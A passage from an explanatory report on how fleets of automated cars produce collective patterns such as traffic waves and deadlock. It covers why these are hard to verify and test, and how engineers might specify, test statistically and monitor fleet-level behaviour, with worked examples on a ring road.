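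The criticism of the formula is fair, but the monitoring is still useful. If the system-level monitor raises an alarm and no local monitor does, engineers know that they have overlooked something. For a fleet, where the components are whole cars, X could be most of the problem. If the system goal is that no junction stays blocked for more than five minutes, and each car's goal is to cross when its path is clear, then X includes every way in which the cars can block one another's paths.

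Established development methods depend on a similar division of goals. According to *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022), standards such as ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, build on the V-model. In this model, engineers divide a system's requirements among its parts, then test the parts, larger assemblies and finally the whole. This assumes they know the requirements at the start. But nobody draws up requirements for a whole road and divides them among carmakers.

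### Checking every number of cars

Even if engineers have written the right collective requirement, they still have to check that the system meets it. A computer can do this for a fixed system with a finite number of states. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave an algorithm for this in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*. Its running time grows in proportion to both the size of the specification and the size of the graph of all the system's states.

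But the graph grows very quickly with the number of cars. If each car can be in any of ten positions and have any of five speeds, one car has 50 states, four cars together have 6.25 million, and ten have nearly 10¹⁷.

A road can also hold any number of cars, and a system that passes its checks with ten may still fail with eleven. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that checking every size is undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in all cases.

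Any computer program can be turned into a family of systems, one for each number n, where the system of size n runs the program for n steps and gridlocks if the program finishes within them. A computer can check any one of these systems, but no method can always tell whether some size gridlocks. Such a method could also tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

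Real cars are unlike these contrived systems, and in some special cases checking groups up to a certain size is enough. Computer scientists call that size a cut-off. If a property holds for every group up to the cut-off, it holds for all larger groups. At a crossroads with one lane on each arm, only the four cars at the front compete to cross, and the cars behind them can't affect who goes first. Four is therefore a cut-off for deadlock among the front cars. If each car gives way to the right, checking groups of one, two and three would find nothing wrong, but checking groups of four would find the deadlock.

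For collisions between identical cars, the cut-off may be as low as two. A collision involves two cars, so if those two could still make the same moves with all the others removed, any collision in a large group could also occur with only two cars present. Researchers have proved small cut-offs for some rings of identical programs that pass around a single token, which serves as permission to act. Algorithms can also check some kinds of large groups for deadlock directly.

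These arguments fail when additional cars create behaviour that a smaller group can't have. In the earlier example of cars on a ring, where a is 2 per second, the steepness of V determines how many cars it takes for a small disturbance to grow:

| Slope of V (per second) | Smallest ring on which a disturbance grows |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 cars |
| 1.1 | 11 cars |
| 1.01 | 32 cars |
| 1.001 | 100 cars |
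| 1 or less | None |

No fixed number of test cars is enough for every slope, because the required number rises without limit as the slope approaches 1. (The disturbance also grows very slowly near that slope, so the largest rings matter least in practice.) However, the formula shows that no ring of any size is unstable if the slope is at most a/2.

The undecidability results concern the general problem and don't rule out proofs about simple models, such as the one for the ring. Sifakis and Harel therefore go too far when they conclude from these results that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible. Their conclusion is more convincing for complete driving software in real traffic, where cars differ from one another, join and leave at any time, and interact with different cars as they move. Cars may also form organised groups, such as platoons, in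 which a car's rules depend on its place.

### Tests with one automated car

Physical tests and simulations usually test one vehicle while the other traffic follows a script or a recording. If the automated car brakes harder than the driver it replaces in the recording, the recorded car behind it continues as before and may even drive through it. A jam forms when each vehicle reacts to the one ahead, so a replay can't show whether the automated car's braking would cause one.

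Better simulations include traffic that responds. *Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020) describes OmniCAV, a British project that reproduced a 32-kilometre loop of roads in Oxfordshire and filled it with simulated road users. Moylan, who works for one of the companies that built OmniCAV, argues that testing a system in isolation is becoming less effective as systems interact more. But the project tested one company's automated vehicle in mixed traffic. Testers would have to put a thousand copies of that vehicle in the simulation to find out how that many affect one another.

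Moylan notes that human drivers respond differently from one another to the same conditions, while cars with the same software respond alike. Simulated traffic based on varied human drivers may therefore break up a pattern that a uniform fleet would sustain.

Road trials with small fleets have the same gap, because automated cars rarely meet in groups. If 1 per cent of cars are automated and cars arrive at random, all four cars at a full four-way stop will be automated about once in 100 million cases. The rate rises to once in 10,000 at 10 per cent and once in 16 at 50 per cent. Robotaxis gather in the same districts, so they meet more often than random arrivals would predict, but a tenfold increase in their share still makes some encounters thousands of times more common.

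More mileage wouldn't necessarily help. Moylan cites an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that automated cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers, with 95 per cent confidence and a precision of 20 per cent. At the assumed rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance corresponds to about 96 deaths. But if the cars drove those miles on separate roads, they would never meet one another, and the result wouldn't show how they behave together.

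Testers also have to choose which traffic conditions to include. According to Sifakis, many methods test simple situations and assume similar results in more complex but logically equivalent ones. If a car follows another safely in one lane, for instance, testers may infer that adding vehicles in other lanes makes no difference. That may hold for the car's safety, but not for collective behaviour if the added vehicles push the road past a critical density. In Safarov and colleagues' simulation of a crossing, changing only the density brought one road to a standstill.

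Sifakis and Harel discuss a related method, metamorphic testing, which groups scenarios that should satisfy the same properties and tests one from each group. This saves a lot of work if the grouping is right. But for traffic waves, a ring of five cars may belong in a different group from a ring of six, even if all the cars have the same speed and spacing.

There is also no accepted measure of when testing is complete. Software engineers can measure the share of a program's code that their tests have run. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, because nobody has a full list of requirements and scenarios from which to calculate a share. The code measure is also of little use for neural networks. Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues (2019) point out in *Panel Summaries and Notes* that a single test can run all of a network's code while revealing almost nothing about whether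 the network classifies its inputs correctly.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 15622, ISO 21448, UL 4600 and the UN regulations on automated lane keeping and driver assistance do not appear to require string stability or to limit what a fleet may do together. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of driving rules, does neither.

ISO 15622 is the most relevant standard because it covers ACC. It sets the permitted range of time gaps and limits how strongly the system may brake and accelerate. Its tests check, for example, whether a car detects the vehicle ahead and follows the right one on a bend. A car can pass all of them and still amplify slow fluctuations in the speed of the vehicle ahead, as many production models do.

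Moylan says that ISO 26262, one of the main safety standards, centres on faults in a single system and so is unlikely to reveal safety problems that come from emergent behaviour. ISO 21448, another main standard, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor can't cope with glare. Moylan reads it as covering emergent behaviour, but only the risk of harm to people falls within its scope. An engineer could use it to examine a crash in a line of ACC cars, but not a jam that only causes delays.

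UL 4600 asks a company to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its autonomous product is acceptably safe. Humphrey and colleagues, whose panel included Koopman, say the standard emphasises monitoring to detect invalid assumptions and gaps in coverage. A thorough safety case could therefore include the assumption that remote staff always answer promptly, and require the company to check it as its fleet grows. But someone has to think of that assumption first, and the standard leaves the company to decide what limits to set.

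UN Regulations 157, on automated lane keeping, and 171, on driver assistance, set rules for approving a type of vehicle. Regulation 157 sets a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead and requirements for avoiding collisions. These requirements protect the occupants and people nearby, but they don't limit how much a line of approved cars may amplify a disturbance. A general duty to drive smoothly wouldn't be enough, because it would give a tester no figure to apply to a line of ten cars.

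Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) shows most clearly what a rule for one car leaves out, because it is mathematical. It defines the safe distance behind another vehicle as

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where v is the follower's speed, v_f the leader's, ρ the follower's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking it can be relied on to apply, and B the hardest the leader might brake. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 39 metres.

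The unstable ACC cars in the earlier worked example keep a gap of 45 metres at that speed. In a line of these cars, a slow 1 km/h ripple in speed grows to about 5 km/h over ten cars, yet none of the ten gets closer to the car ahead than its safe distance. About the twelfth car would be the first to break the rule. RSS would then require that car to brake firmly, which would probably make the disturbance worse for the cars behind.

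Under RSS, a car must also not insist on its right of way if another car takes it. If every road user follows the rules and the assumptions about braking hold, nobody causes a collision. But the rules do not guarantee that every car gets across a junction.

Regulators have practical reasons for dealing with single vehicles. A manufacturer can bring a vehicle to a test track and answer for its faults, and an operator can answer for its own fleet, but nobody is responsible for the mixture of several companies' cars on one road. Humphrey and colleagues recommend that autonomous systems in the same domain be designed to work together, partly to avoid unwanted emergent behaviour. This recommendation is hard to enforce against any one company because it is addressed to all of them.

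### Forgotten requirements or new foundations

If the missing requirement is easy to write once someone has noticed it, calling the behaviour "emergent" may only mean that someone forgot the requirement. Rushby leans towards this view, attributing all emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements, of what the components can do, or of how they interact.

The history of ACC supports him. Control engineers knew about string stability long before researchers found production cars that lacked it, and the requirement can be stated in one line. Deadlock is just as familiar. In these cases, carmakers and regulators could have borrowed an existing requirement from another field without any new theory.

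Harel and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need new engineering foundations because they will face conditions that nobody can predict during development, and the possible combinations grow exponentially. Engineers can't yet describe some of those conditions precisely, or say what the system should do in them. They also want modelling languages that can describe a queue or a platoon directly, without building it from the position and speed of each member. Harel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a program that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it", and argue that testing is necessary partly because it reveals things nobody thought to ask about.

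Their position paper argues mostly from examples, many of which concern one robot among people. It doesn't show that existing methods have failed for jams or deadlocks, which traffic physics and computer science already model well. Its case is stronger for checking real fleets. Engineers can easily write "no gridlock" as a requirement, but they still have to work out which of the possible mixtures of cars to test, and how to prove that the untested ones won't gridlock.

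Even if we treat emergence as ignorance, that ignorance can still be hard to remove. Rushby describes a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini to rate engineers' ignorance of each part of a system as low, medium or high, and to work out how the ratings combine. If the total is too high, the engineers replace a poorly understood part with a simpler one. A carmaker can replace a sensor in its own car, but it can't replace its competitors' cars, whose software is secret and may change overnight.

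The two positions are closer than they first appear, because Rushby also considers widespread emergent misbehaviour inevitable as engineers build systems from parts they don't fully understand. He concludes that "in no cases will it be business as usual". For known patterns, his diagnosis suggests that writing down the requirements is an easy first step. New methods are most needed for patterns nobody has seen yet and for mixtures of vehicles too varied for existing models.

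## How can engineers specify collective behaviour without predicting trajectories?

Engineers can specify the collective state of the traffic, which is often predictable even when the path of each car is not. On the ring described earlier, at 40 cars per kilometre, a small error in spacing doubles about every 12 seconds while the wave is growing. Predicting each car's position one minute further ahead during that time therefore requires starting positions about 32 times as accurate. Engineers can forecast that a jam will form without such precision, and they need only that forecast to check a requirement such as "no car on this road comes to a stop".

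### Order parameters with permitted ranges

A requirement of this kind consists of an order parameter and the range it must stay in. For stop-and-go waves, the obvious order parameter is the spread of speeds, measured as the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical car's speed is from the average). An engineer might limit this standard deviation to 2 metres per second.

Complete gridlock would satisfy that limit alone, because cars that have all stopped have the same speed. Adding a minimum average speed rules this out. A small jam can also go undetected in a large group. If five cars out of 1,000 are stationary and the rest travel at 28 metres per second, the spread is just under 2. The engineer could calculate the spread separately for each kilometre of road, or also limit the number of stationary cars.

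Other patterns need other order parameters. The limits in this table are only illustrations.

| Pattern | Order parameter | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | Spread of speeds on each kilometre | 2 metres per second |
| Amplification along a line | Last car's dip in speed divided by the first car's | 1 |
| Cars abreast at one speed | Time for which they hold up a queue in every lane | 30 seconds |
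| Channel capture at a crossing | Longest wait on either road | 2 minutes |
| Deadlock | Time for which cars wait in a closed loop | 10 seconds |
| Queue for remote help | Number of cars waiting for an answer | 30 cars |

A model can help set the limit. In the earlier example of 800 robotaxis with 20 remote operators, the queue grew by itself once more than 63 cars were waiting, so a limit of 30 would leave time to act.

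### A map of states, with a margin

An order parameter tells engineers which state the traffic is in, but they also want to know which conditions lead to that state. They can draw a map with density on one axis and a setting of the cars on the other, and mark where each state occurs. For the cars on the ring, uniform flow withstands small disturbances as long as the slope of the target-speed curve multiplied by the response time is below one-half. With the same curve as before, this gives

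| Response time (s) | Densities at which uniform flow is unstable (cars per km) |
|---|---|
| 0.33 or less | None |
| 0.5 | 32–54 |
| 1 | 27–74 |
| 2 | 25–105 |

A specification can then require a margin from the stability boundary. For cars that respond in 0.5 seconds, a limit of 25 cars per kilometre is about 20 per cent below the threshold density. Uniform flow at that limit is only about 5 per cent below its peak. The margin also allows for cars that respond more slowly, since at 25 cars per kilometre the response time could rise to 1.8 seconds before uniform flow became unstable.

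The slope is a rate per second and the response time is in seconds, so their product has no units, and a single value of it can describe many combinations of settings. *Detection and Learning of Unexpected Behaviors of Systems of Dynamical Systems* (2017), an Air Force Research Laboratory report on research at Northeastern University, applies the same idea to drones that monitor a plume. The researchers used machine learning to find the boundaries between good and bad group behaviour in terms of unitless quantities. A controller could then measure how close the drones were to a boundary and change their instructions before they crossed it.

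A map based on small disturbances leaves out the metastable region, where a large disturbance can start a jam. Chattopadhyay and Gupta (2024), in *Anticipating Tipping Points for Disordered Traffic*, calculated the boundaries of both the unstable and metastable regions for a model of roads where vehicles of different sizes overtake without keeping to lanes. More overtaking enlarged the unstable region. Above a certain rate, their method could no longer locate the metastable region, though one may still exist.

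### How large a disturbance the flow survives

In metastable traffic, the engineer must also specify the disturbances that traffic must recover from. The region of attraction (or basin of attraction) of a state is the set of all starting conditions from which the system returns to that state. For 25 cars, each condition consists of 25 positions and 25 speeds, so nobody can map the whole region. A practical alternative is basin stability, the probability that the system returns after a disturbance drawn at random from a chosen set. As *Ambient Forcing* (2022) explains for power grids, researchers usually estimate this probability by simulating many random disturbances and counting how often the system returns. If traffic recovers after 970 of 1,000 disturbances, the estimate is 0.97.

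In single-node basin stability, the power-grid version, researchers disturb one part of the grid and leave the rest in its normal state. On a road, the equivalent is one car braking. The simulated disturbance must be physically possible. On a ring, for instance, the headways always add up to the length of the ring, so one can't grow unless others shrink.

A system may do something unacceptable before it returns to the wanted state. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015) therefore defines survivability as the probability that a system stays within a desirable region for a given time after a disturbance. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) describes power grids that resynchronise after their frequency has left the permitted band. Similarly, traffic that flows smoothly again after several cars have had to make emergency stops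 would count as a success under basin stability but a failure under survivability.

Both probabilities depend on the disturbances chosen for the test. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) points out this weakness in basin stability and proposes a different measure, the stability threshold, based on how small a disturbance must be to be safe. The two measures can give conflicting results, since traffic might recover from 999 random disturbances in 1,000 and still jam when three particular cars each tap the brake at the wrong moment. Engineers would probably care more about the probability for everyday driving, but they would need the threshold to assess the risk of a deliberate attack.

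### Requirements over time

Most requirements also involve time. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements, and signal temporal logic (STL) is a version for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. It has an operator F for "eventually" and an operator G for "always", each with a time window. If σ is the spread of speeds in metres per second, "the spread returns to 2 or less within 60 seconds" becomes

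F[0,60] (σ ≤ 2)

A computer can check this on any recording of the traffic. Writing it out also exposes a gap, because the spread could dip below 2 for a moment and then rise again. To require that it stays low for the next five minutes, the engineer writes

F[0,60] G[0,300] (σ ≤ 2)

Standard temporal logic was developed for single systems, so a formula about a fleet may have to refer to each vehicle separately. Researchers have extended it to groups in two main ways, which have similar names. *Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan and Julius, 2020) uses SwarmSTL, whose formulas refer to averages over the group. The averaged quantity can be any polynomial in a robot's state, such as its position or the square of its position. The basic statements compare a weighted sum of these averages with a constant.

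The spread of speeds doesn't quite fit that pattern, because its square is the average of the squared speeds minus the square of the average speed. But if the target speed u is known, the average of (v − u)², where v is each car's speed, does fit. This average is never smaller than the square of the spread, so keeping it at or below 4 keeps the spread at or below 2. The same limit also rules out gridlock, because stationary cars are far from the target speed.

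The other extension counts vehicles. *Census Signal Temporal Logic Inference for Multi-Agent Group Behavior Analysis* (2016) uses an inner formula to describe one agent's behaviour and an outer formula to specify how many agents satisfy it. The inner formula could be "this car has been stationary for 10 seconds" and the outer one "at most two cars satisfy this at any time". Counting linear temporal logic does something similar in discrete time steps. The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) traces it to work by Sahin and others in 2019. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) gives the example of requiring that at least half the agents eventually satisfy a condition at the same moment.

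Because these formulas don't identify which cars must satisfy the condition, they can also make planning easier. *Swarm-STL* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning method for groups of robots, for tasks that need a certain number of robots but not particular ones. The method draws an ellipsoid around each group, plans a path for the ellipsoid, and then steers the robots to stay inside it. Computing time depends on the number of groups, not the number of robots, and the method was significantly faster than the usual approach with six or more robots. A robotaxi company could use such a requirement to have 30 cars near a stadium by the end of a match. However, the method assumes that one planner controls every robot in the group, so it wouldn't work for mixed traffic.

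### How many runs are enough

Once a formula gives a clear pass or fail for each run, engineers can treat runs like samples from a production line, a method called statistical model checking. It requires a simulator with realistic random variation and independent runs, but no knowledge of how the simulator works inside, so carmakers could supply their driving software for such tests in sealed form. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) uses the tool MultiVeStA, which keeps running an external simulator until the results reach the accuracy the user asked for.

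Suppose that 300 runs produce no failure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. An engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, ruling out a failure rate of ε or more with confidence 1 − δ takes

n = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

runs without a failure. *SMC-ES* (2026), which automatically designs control policies and verifies them, relies on a guarantee of this form. Its checking algorithm either returns counterexamples or establishes, with the chosen confidence, that failures are at most as frequent as the chosen limit.

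Estimating the failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it is low. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, an estimate is within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ after

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 18,400, and halving the permitted error quadruples the number. The bound is cautious because it holds whatever the true rate is. The usual bell-curve approximation gives 9,600 in the worst case.

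| Aim, with 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Show that failures are below 1%, with none observed | 299 |
| Show that failures are below 1%, with one allowed | 473 |
| Show that failures are below 0.1%, with none observed | 2,995 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point | 18,445 |

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to extend the method to quantiles and to the average of the worst outcomes. The inequality implies that the same 18,400 runs used to estimate one failure rate are also enough to estimate the whole distribution of recovery times to within one percentage point. An engineer could read off how long the slowest 5 per cent of recoveries take, but not the exact length of the longest.

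The calculation no longer holds if engineers test many versions of the software and keep one that passes. With 20 versions that each fail in 1 per cent of runs, the chance that at least one completes 300 runs without a failure is 63 per cent. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) compares this to tossing fair coins in a million experiments, keeping the one with the most heads and concluding that the coin is biased. Engineers can either test the chosen version again with 300 new runs or require more failure-free runs from every version at the start, about 600 each for 20 versions.

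### A worked specification for cars on a ring

Engineers can combine these tools for a single-lane ring one kilometre long. The cars are identical, respond in 0.5 seconds and have small random variations in their driving.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Range of densities | 10 to 25 cars per kilometre |
| Wanted state | A speed spread of at most 2 metres per second, and an average speed of at least 90% of that in uniform flow |
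| Forbidden states | Any gap below 2 metres; any car slower than 1 metre per second for more than 5 seconds |
| Disturbances | One car, chosen at random, brakes at 1 to 4 metres per second squared for 1 to 4 seconds, then follows its normal rule |
| Recovery | The wanted state returns within 60 seconds of the end of braking and lasts for the next five minutes |
| Pass rule | No failures in 300 runs at each of the 16 whole-number densities |

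If W stands for the wanted state and B for the forbidden ones, each run must satisfy

G (not B) and F[0,60] G[0,300] W

where the first part covers the whole run and the second starts when the braking ends. The strongest disturbance takes 16 metres per second off one car's speed. With 25 cars, that raises the spread to about 3 metres per second before any other car reacts, so the traffic has to recover to pass. On a ring of 100 cars, the same braking would raise the spread to only 1.6, which is why the specification has to fix the length of road.

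Four invented runs show how the formula decides.

| Cars | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | The spread never exceeds 1 metre per second | Pass |
| 25 | The spread falls below 2 after 85 seconds and stays there | Fail: recovery takes too long |
| 24 | The spread falls below 2 after 40 seconds, but one car has stood still for 8 seconds | Fail: forbidden state |
| 22 | All the cars switch to a cautious mode and travel evenly at 40 km/h | Fail: average speed too low |

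The second run would count as a success for basin stability, since the flow does return to normal. The fourth run could not happen under the simple following rule, but engineers should write specifications that also work for software they haven't seen. None of the four decisions depends on which car braked or where on the ring it was.

Testing each density separately matters because failures may be concentrated near the upper limit. Suppose the traffic failed in 10 per cent of runs with 25 cars and never with fewer. If engineers spread only 300 runs across all 16 densities, they would see no failures about one time in seven. Running 300 at each density takes 4,800 runs, or 800 hours of simulated driving at 10 minutes each, which is easy for a computer but hardly feasible on a test track. The 16 tests do not need the correction required when choosing between versions, because the traffic must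 pass all of them. If its failure rate at any density were 1 per cent or more, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the 300 runs at that density without a failure.

However, this rule often rejects good systems. Traffic that fails once in 1,000 runs at every density has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing all 4,800 runs without a failure. Allowing one failure in 473 runs at each density gives the same assurance and raises that chance of passing to about 25 per cent, but requires roughly 2,800 more runs. Engineers have to choose between the rules before testing, because adding runs after a failure invalidates the stated confidence.

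### Early warnings and when they fail

Testing a specification in advance covers only the conditions that engineers simulated, so an operator would also want a warning when real traffic approaches a threshold. Near many thresholds, the forces that restore the normal state weaken, so the system takes longer to recover from each disturbance. This is called critical slowing down. New disturbances arrive before old ones have died out, so fluctuations grow (higher variance) and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation).

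In the equations for a one-kilometre ring, the longest wave shrinks to about a third of its size in 160 seconds with 28 cars, 280 seconds with 30, and 630 seconds with 31. With 32 cars it no longer shrinks. But recovery is also slow with only 20 cars, taking 530 seconds, because at that density cars hardly respond to their headways and so even them out slowly. Slow recovery alone is therefore ambiguous, and an operator would also need to check that fluctuations in speed are growing.

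Chattopadhyay and Gupta tested such signals in their model of disordered traffic. They kept the density low for two simulated hours, then raised it steadily to the threshold while recording traffic on a short stretch of the loop. Variance and autocorrelation rose gradually before the jam, whether the resulting waves were regular or chaotic. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) applies the same approach to drones.

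Evidence from real roads is thinner. *Sample entropy for graph signals* (2026) analysed motorway data with a measure of irregularity that accounts for which sensors are upstream of which. The measure peaked at the onset of congestion, about 20 minutes before the other irregularity measures in the comparison. This lead doesn't necessarily mean 20 minutes' warning of a jam, and it doesn't establish how many false alarms the measure would raise over a year.

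The signals can also come too late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, studied systems in which a slow change eventually removes the stable state altogether. A sensor usually picks up unrelated fluctuations as well, which in traffic might come from hills or lorries, and these hide the growing ones. Suppose an alarm sounds when the measured variance has risen by 50 per cent. Their formula then gives the distance to the threshold that is left at that moment, as a share of the distance at the start:

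| Share of the initial variance that carries the signal | Distance left when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 0.04% |

The ring has a different kind of threshold, and variance grows in inverse proportion to the distance from it. The alarm would come earlier on the ring, with 17 per cent of that distance left if a tenth of the variance carries the signal.

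Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also note that conditions must change much more slowly than the system recovers. If density on the ring rises from 25 to 32 cars per kilometre in 20 minutes of rush hour, and each recovery takes at least 160 seconds, the operator sees at most seven recoveries, which is very little data for detecting a trend.

Some transitions give no such warning. In metastable flow, one vehicle braking hard can cause a jam while density stays constant, so there may be no gradual weakening to detect. A review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), *Early warning signals*, found that critical slowing down does not precede every abrupt shift and can occur without one. Variance and autocorrelation can even fall before a shift. According to *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019), this happens when the region of attraction shrinks while the pull towards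 its centre strengthens. The system then recovers faster from small disturbances, but a smaller disturbance than before can push it out of the region.

An alarm of this kind is worth having if it is cheap, but its silence is not evidence that traffic is safe. That evidence has to come from the required margin from the threshold.

### AERoS and the cloakroom robots

Robot engineers have gone further than road engineers in building a safety process around collective behaviour. *AERoS* (2023) takes a method for assuring the safety of machine learning and adapts it to swarms, which are groups of robots that coordinate through local interaction. Its example is a cloakroom for events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots collect jackets, store them in boxes and return them. The process has six stages, and each produces an argument for the safety case.

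In the first stage, engineers set the scope by describing the surroundings, the robots and what the swarm should achieve. They then look for hazards at the level of the swarm, such as robots blocking an important route, and trace how one robot's failure could spread through its neighbours to cause such a hazard.

In the second stage, they turn the hazards into measurable requirements for performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment. Many of these are order parameters with limits:

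- At most 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, or 20 per cent in the worst case. A robot counts as stationary if it hasn't moved for 10 seconds.
- If half the robots have faults in half their wheel motors, the number of stationary robots may rise by at most 10 per cent.
- At most five robots may ask a trained person for help at the same time.

A requirement like the limit on requests for help could have drawn attention to Waymo's backlog before the San Francisco power cut. An operator can't meet that limit on the road simply by forbidding a sixth car to request help, because a car that needs help and doesn't request it is still in the way. The operator would have to reduce the need for help or add staff.

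In the third stage, engineers determine which data and test conditions they need. They must rerun the simulations with faults and in varied surroundings, and decide in advance how they will measure success. They must also repeat each simulation "a sufficient number of times" for the results to be representative. *AERoS* gives no number, but the sample-size formulas could supply one.

In the fourth stage, engineers choose rules for the individual robots that should produce the desired group behaviour. They can write the rules by hand, copy them from nature or let a computer evolve them, then test the result. In the fifth stage, they verify the behaviour against each safety requirement, using a method suited to that requirement. For a broken wheel motor, *AERoS* recommends simulation or physical tests because the mechanics are hard to model formally. For the share of stationary robots, it recommends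 a probabilistic model of how long robots remain in each state.

In the sixth stage, deployment, engineers record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, then try the swarm in realistic surroundings where they can shut the whole system down in an emergency. Shutting down is a reasonable fallback for small robots in a storeroom but a poor one for robotaxis, as was clear when cars stopped across Wuhan.

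*AERoS* offers a process and example requirements, but it doesn't prove that the cloakroom is safe. It also doesn't work the example through all six stages, a limitation stated in the paper. The simulation used to check the requirements reproduced a 4 by 4 metre laboratory, and a cloakroom for 10,000 guests could easily have patterns that don't fit in that space. *AERoS* also assumes that one organisation designs the whole swarm.

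### Detecting emergent behaviour at run time

Engineers can also look for collective behaviour while the vehicles are in service. Szabo (2024), in *Complex Systems Modeling and Analysis*, distinguishes live analysis from post-mortem analysis, which uses recordings after a run ends. Most existing methods are post-mortem and try to trace the cause of a pattern somebody has already seen. In one case, researchers used this approach to find which interactions had caused traffic jams.

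One live method needs no previous observation. It compares everything the whole system does with everything its parts would do separately, and counts the difference as emergent. This resembles the test of whether a car would behave the same way alone. The number of possible behaviours grows so fast that the method becomes impractical for large systems. Following only a few variables takes less computation, but an expert has to choose them.

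Yan and Julius let each robot estimate the group's averages without a central monitor. Each robot starts with its own value. Pairs of robots then exchange estimates and both adopt the average of the two, so after enough exchanges every estimate is close to the group's average. Each robot also calculates how large its error could be, and from that a level of confidence that the group satisfies a formula. The method assumes that the communication links never change and that every robot knows the whole network. Cars on a motorway would meet neither condition, because their neighbours change constantly.

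*Reasoning About Emergent Behaviors at Runtime*, a thesis at the University of California, Irvine, presents three monitoring tools. One, DRIVE, checks for violations of local properties that together endanger a whole group. In a simulated platoon of lorries, it found every violation of the safety properties, and each query took at most 11 milliseconds. Another, LOCoCAT, identifies the type of anomaly from vehicle data. It scored up to 99 per cent within 50 milliseconds on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Both tools are fast, but the thesis uses "emergent behaviour" for any unexpected driving situation, including those involving a single vehicle. DRIVE also can check only properties that someone has already written.

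False alarms matter more in continuous service than in a short test. A monitor that checks a fleet once a minute and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate raises about 14 false alarms a day, so staff may well start to ignore it.

### Patterns that nobody specified

Engineers using any of these tools can still fail to anticipate a requirement. If nobody thought to limit how long cars may drive side by side, a fleet that blocks every lane of a motorway would satisfy the ring specification and thousands of others like it.

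A partial answer is novelty search, in which a program searches simulations for unusual patterns instead of known failures. The program describes each simulated run by a dozen general measures, such as average speed, the share of cars stationary, the number of lane changes and the longest wait. It keeps the runs that differ most from all earlier ones, varies their starting conditions slightly and runs them again. Because the program selects runs for being different, it can find patterns that nobody has defined as bad. For example, two cars that travel side by side for ten minutes would stand out if one of the measures were the time between overtakings.

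A person then has to look at the unusual runs and decide which are unwanted, as Harel and colleagues would expect. This is easier than imagining an unwanted pattern from nothing. Once someone has recognised the pattern, they can write it as a formula and add it to every later test. But the search can't find a pattern that leaves all the chosen measures unchanged, so engineers still have to anticipate something about the pattern when they choose what to measure.

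### What simulations leave out

Statistical confidence from simulation applies to the simulator, not to real traffic. If the simulator gives every robotaxi an immediate answer from remote staff, the queue that formed in San Francisco will never appear in 18,400 runs or any larger number. More runs reduce the error from chance, but they can't reveal the effects of a connection between vehicles that the simulator leaves out.

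Swarm research has this weakness too. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) surveyed 330 recent conference papers on controlling, verifying or managing swarms. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent tested more than three drones outdoors. Most of the rest relied on simulation or indoor laboratories, where cameras can give each robot an almost exact measurement of its position and the wireless network is local.

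*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) proposes comparing evidence from a formal model of the whole swarm, a simple simulation, a detailed simulation and real robots. Each has different weaknesses. The formal model can cover every state but simplifies the physics, while tests on real robots include all the physics but can be run only a few times. If the detailed simulation predicts that 5 per cent of robots will be stationary, but 15 per cent of the real robots are, engineers know that the simulation is missing something, even if they don't yet know what it is.

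Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all omit the same thing. For example, the laboratory robots might have a human helper nearby, as the simulated ones do. Engineers can reduce this risk by listing every resource that several cars share, such as road space, operators, mobile networks, chargers and map servers, and making each one scarce in the simulation. If a fleet passes with 20 operators, they should also test it with five and with none.

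## Can vehicles be designed to avoid unwanted collective behaviour?

Engineers can prevent or weaken most of these patterns, but usually only by reducing road capacity, adding delay or relying on equipment that can fail. The best-tested remedy is for stop-and-go waves, where one specially controlled car can smooth the flow of the human-driven cars behind it. The proofs that remedies for deadlock work assume that every vehicle cooperates. The evidence for limits on whole fleets still comes mostly from models.

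### One car that calms a ring

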